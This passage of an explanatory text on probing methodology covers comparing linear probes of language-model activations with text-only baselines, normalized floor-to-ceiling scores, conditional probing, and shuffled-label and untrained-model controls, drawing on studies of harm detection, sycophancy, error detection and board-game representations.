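Janes and colleagues' adjusted curve assumes a separate threshold for each value of the nuisance variable, chosen to keep the false-alarm rate equal. In the example above, thresholds of about 1.64 for short answers and 2.64 for long ones would give a false-alarm rate of 5% in both groups but catch only 44% of harmful answers. If 80% of harmful answers are long, the single threshold catches 61%, because long answers score higher and are more likely to be harmful. Separate thresholds are therefore fairer to people who write long harmless texts and more robust if the link between length and harm changes, but they catch less harm while that link lasts.

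Estimating a separate threshold for each stratum also takes a lot of harmless text. With only 100 harmless texts in a stratum, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single false alarm, so one unusual text can determine the threshold.

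## Comparing a probe with what the text alone predicts

Matching, residualization and stratification control only the nuisance variables a researcher has measured. A text-only baseline can cover many surface features at once, including some the researcher did not think to measure. The researcher trains a second classifier on the text alone, using the same examples and labels as the probe. If it predicts the outcome as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations add information beyond the text.

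A model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the input lacks, but they can make the input's information easier to use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decryption, because an encrypted document contains everything about its topic but a reader can't extract it without the key. A probe can beat a text-only baseline because the model has made information in the text easier to extract, or because it has added knowledge from its training, such as where a named city is.

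### From text length to a second language model

A stronger baseline rules out more explanations for a probe's success:

| Baseline | Input | What it means if the probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens or characters | The probe uses more than length |
| Format features | Length, punctuation, bullet points, number of answer options | The probe uses more than length and layout |
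| N-grams | Counts of short sequences of words or characters | The probe uses more than typical words and phrases |
| Separate language model | Another model's activations for the same text | The first model's activations offer something extra, or the other model is weaker |

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes beat the best text-only classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. That classifier used sequences of three to five characters. A classifier using single words reached only 0.679, and one using prompt length scored 0.508, close to chance. Vocabulary alone therefore can't easily explain the probes' success. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model.

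On other tasks, a probe can add little to what the words alone predict. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using single words and word pairs scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Slurs and stock phrases identify many of these examples, as they did when a word-based classifier nearly matched probes for harmful requests. For sentiment, the word classifier scored 0.83 and a probe scored 0.97, because the meaning of a phrase like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

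A baseline also needs the same text the model processed. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper interprets the larger gap as a sign that Llama's activations contain information missing from the text. But the classifier received only the responses, while the model had presumably also processed the user's message, so part of the probe's lead could come from that message.

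Some probes clearly outperform an n-gram baseline. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested whether a probe on a safety classifier's internal state could detect unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Across six tests, the probe caught 29% to 81% of these items, and an n-gram baseline caught 7% to 56%. The probe led by at least 21.6 percentage points in every test.

A simple text baseline can outperform a more complex one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. Word overlap between premises and conclusion separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.642 for a separate text encoder. A probe reached 0.964, but this does not by itself show hidden knowledge,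 because the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached 0.989 and the output-score difference 0.980. Output scores are not a text-only baseline, but they show how much a monitor could learn without activations.

When the models wrote the conclusions themselves, simple format features predicted correctness better than the probes did. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, including length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without understanding the argument.

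### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe that beats its baseline by 0.05 has achieved little if the baseline scored 0.50, but a great deal if it scored 0.94. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore places each probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as n-grams. The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them:

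normalized score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than a prediction from the simple inputs, and 1 means it does as well as the best possible prediction from the full input.

For example, researchers had trained probes on Llama 2 70B to predict the coordinates of places around the world from their names, with an R² of 0.91. Counts of character sequences in the names gave a floor of 0.61. With a ceiling of 1, the normalized score is

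(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77

The probe therefore recovers about 77% of the headroom. Spelling explains much of the raw score, but the model's activations add a lot of information beyond spelling.

The ceiling of 1 is an assumption. Locating a place from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training examples don't provide, so the paper couldn't estimate the true ceiling. The normalized score would rise if the ceiling were lower and fall if the text classifier were better. For example, if a classifier reached 0.75 on spelling alone, the score would fall to 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

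### Published probes against their floors

The paper applied this method to four influential studies. These are some of the results, with R² for places and accuracy for the rest:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 (Llama 2 7B), 0.36 (Llama 2 70B) |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
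| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The 95% interval for the New York floor is 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's probe scored below this interval, and the larger model's scored within it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which helps to locate them. The original researchers suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but larger models could also just make better use of these cues.

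Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes did much better than an n-gram classifier trained and tested the same way, which performed at chance, so they were not carrying over a wording shortcut. The result doesn't rule out output likelihood as an explanation.

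An n-gram classifier predicted user attributes from the text about as accurately as the probes did, and all four probe accuracies lie within its 95% intervals. Researchers had presented these probes as evidence that Llama 2 Chat forms an internal representation of its user. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, and their wording revealed those attributes. When the classifier was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama 2 Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had relied partly on the writing style of the model playing the user.

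The normalized scores are almost meaningless here because there is so little headroom. They range from −0.24 to 0.27, although no probe differs from its floor by more than about two percentage points. The audit also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

A probe can fall below its floor even when the model represents the information researchers are looking for, as the Othello results show. In this board game, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The floor took into account who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. A linear probe for black and white squares did worse than this floor, but a linear probe for the current player's and the opponent's squares recovered 92% of the headroom. The model did track the flips, but it represented each disc's colour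 relative to the player whose turn it was.

### Adding activations to the baseline

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a text baseline's can hide what the activations add. Suppose the text baseline identifies the label for 90% of examples and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right, for an accuracy of 95%. If the activations contain the label only for the other 10%, a probe that guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 55%. A classifier that combines both sources can get every example right, even though the probe alone is only slightly better than chance.

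Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, measures this contribution directly:

gain = score of (baseline + activations) − score of baseline

They used conditional probing to study where RoBERTa, an older language model, represents parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A separate comparison suggested that this information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, while information from the context lasted into deeper layers.

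In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made this comparison for false answers. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and form, the output probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers. In one task, models named cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses by their catalogue identifiers, and the detector had to flag invented ones. Adding activations to this baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data.

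The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response as well as the chosen option, so about a third of the activations' apparent contribution was available in the text.

Conditional gains and normalized scores can disagree when the data change. *How High Is 0.6?* demonstrates this with a small transformer that combines the results of simulated studies. The probe's target was the studies' total precision, which depends partly on how much the true effects vary between studies. The baseline used only each study's reported sampling variance. In the second dataset, sampling noise was larger relative to the differences between studies, so the results revealed less about those differences. The figures are R² values, averaged over five training runs:

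| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gain from adding activations | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The gain and the headroom both fall by about half, so the model still recovers the same share of what can be learned from the data. This share is better evidence of how well the model represents the target than the gain, which on its own would suggest that the representation is worse. The gain is the more relevant measure for deciding whether to use activations in a monitor.

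This advantage mostly disappears when researchers set the ceiling to 1, as in the audit of language models. If new data contain less information about the target, the true ceiling falls but the assumed one stays at 1. The normalized score then falls even if the model recovers the same share of the available information.

### Shuffled labels and untrained models

In a shuffled-label control, researchers randomly reassign the training labels and retrain the probe. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted examples into three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, the average accuracy was 0.332, close to chance. A much higher figure would suggest a leak between the training and test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related control, which subtracts the probe's accuracy on a task with random labels from its accuracy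 on the real task. A small difference suggests that the probe is flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

Neither version detects nuisance variables. Shuffling breaks the link between length and harm along with every other link, so a probe that detects only length would also fall to chance and pass the test.

An untrained-model control helps researchers avoid a different mistake, crediting a model's training with something that random weights would also provide. Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with 20 copies that had random weights, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

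The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat every copy to be significant at the 5% level. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a test with more copies might have detected it.

### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

How much a probe appears to add depends on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on activations to predict when a model's answers to physics problems would be sensitive to shortcuts. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but beat a predictor based on the entropy of the model's output by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

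A baseline that combines several predictors can be weaker than one of them alone. In the same paper, adding activations to a combined baseline raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. But entropy alone reached 0.727, so the gain over the best simple predictor was 0.045 instead of 0.067. Li, Ma and Wang guarded against this by checking that their combined baseline was not substantially worse than any of its parts. Too little training data can also weaken a baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-based classifier's AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

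A strong baseline can hide a real signal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used activations from a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared probes on that model with probes on other models that had processed the same question. On the full test sets, the other models' activations usually worked about as well. A model could still have special information about its own answers that this comparison missed, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other.

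Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations gave slightly better predictions in all nine comparisons, but in mathematics they still had no advantage. This selection puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's own success now favors the wrong prediction. This may explain part of the gap on factual questions, although such a sign would itself be information specific to one model.
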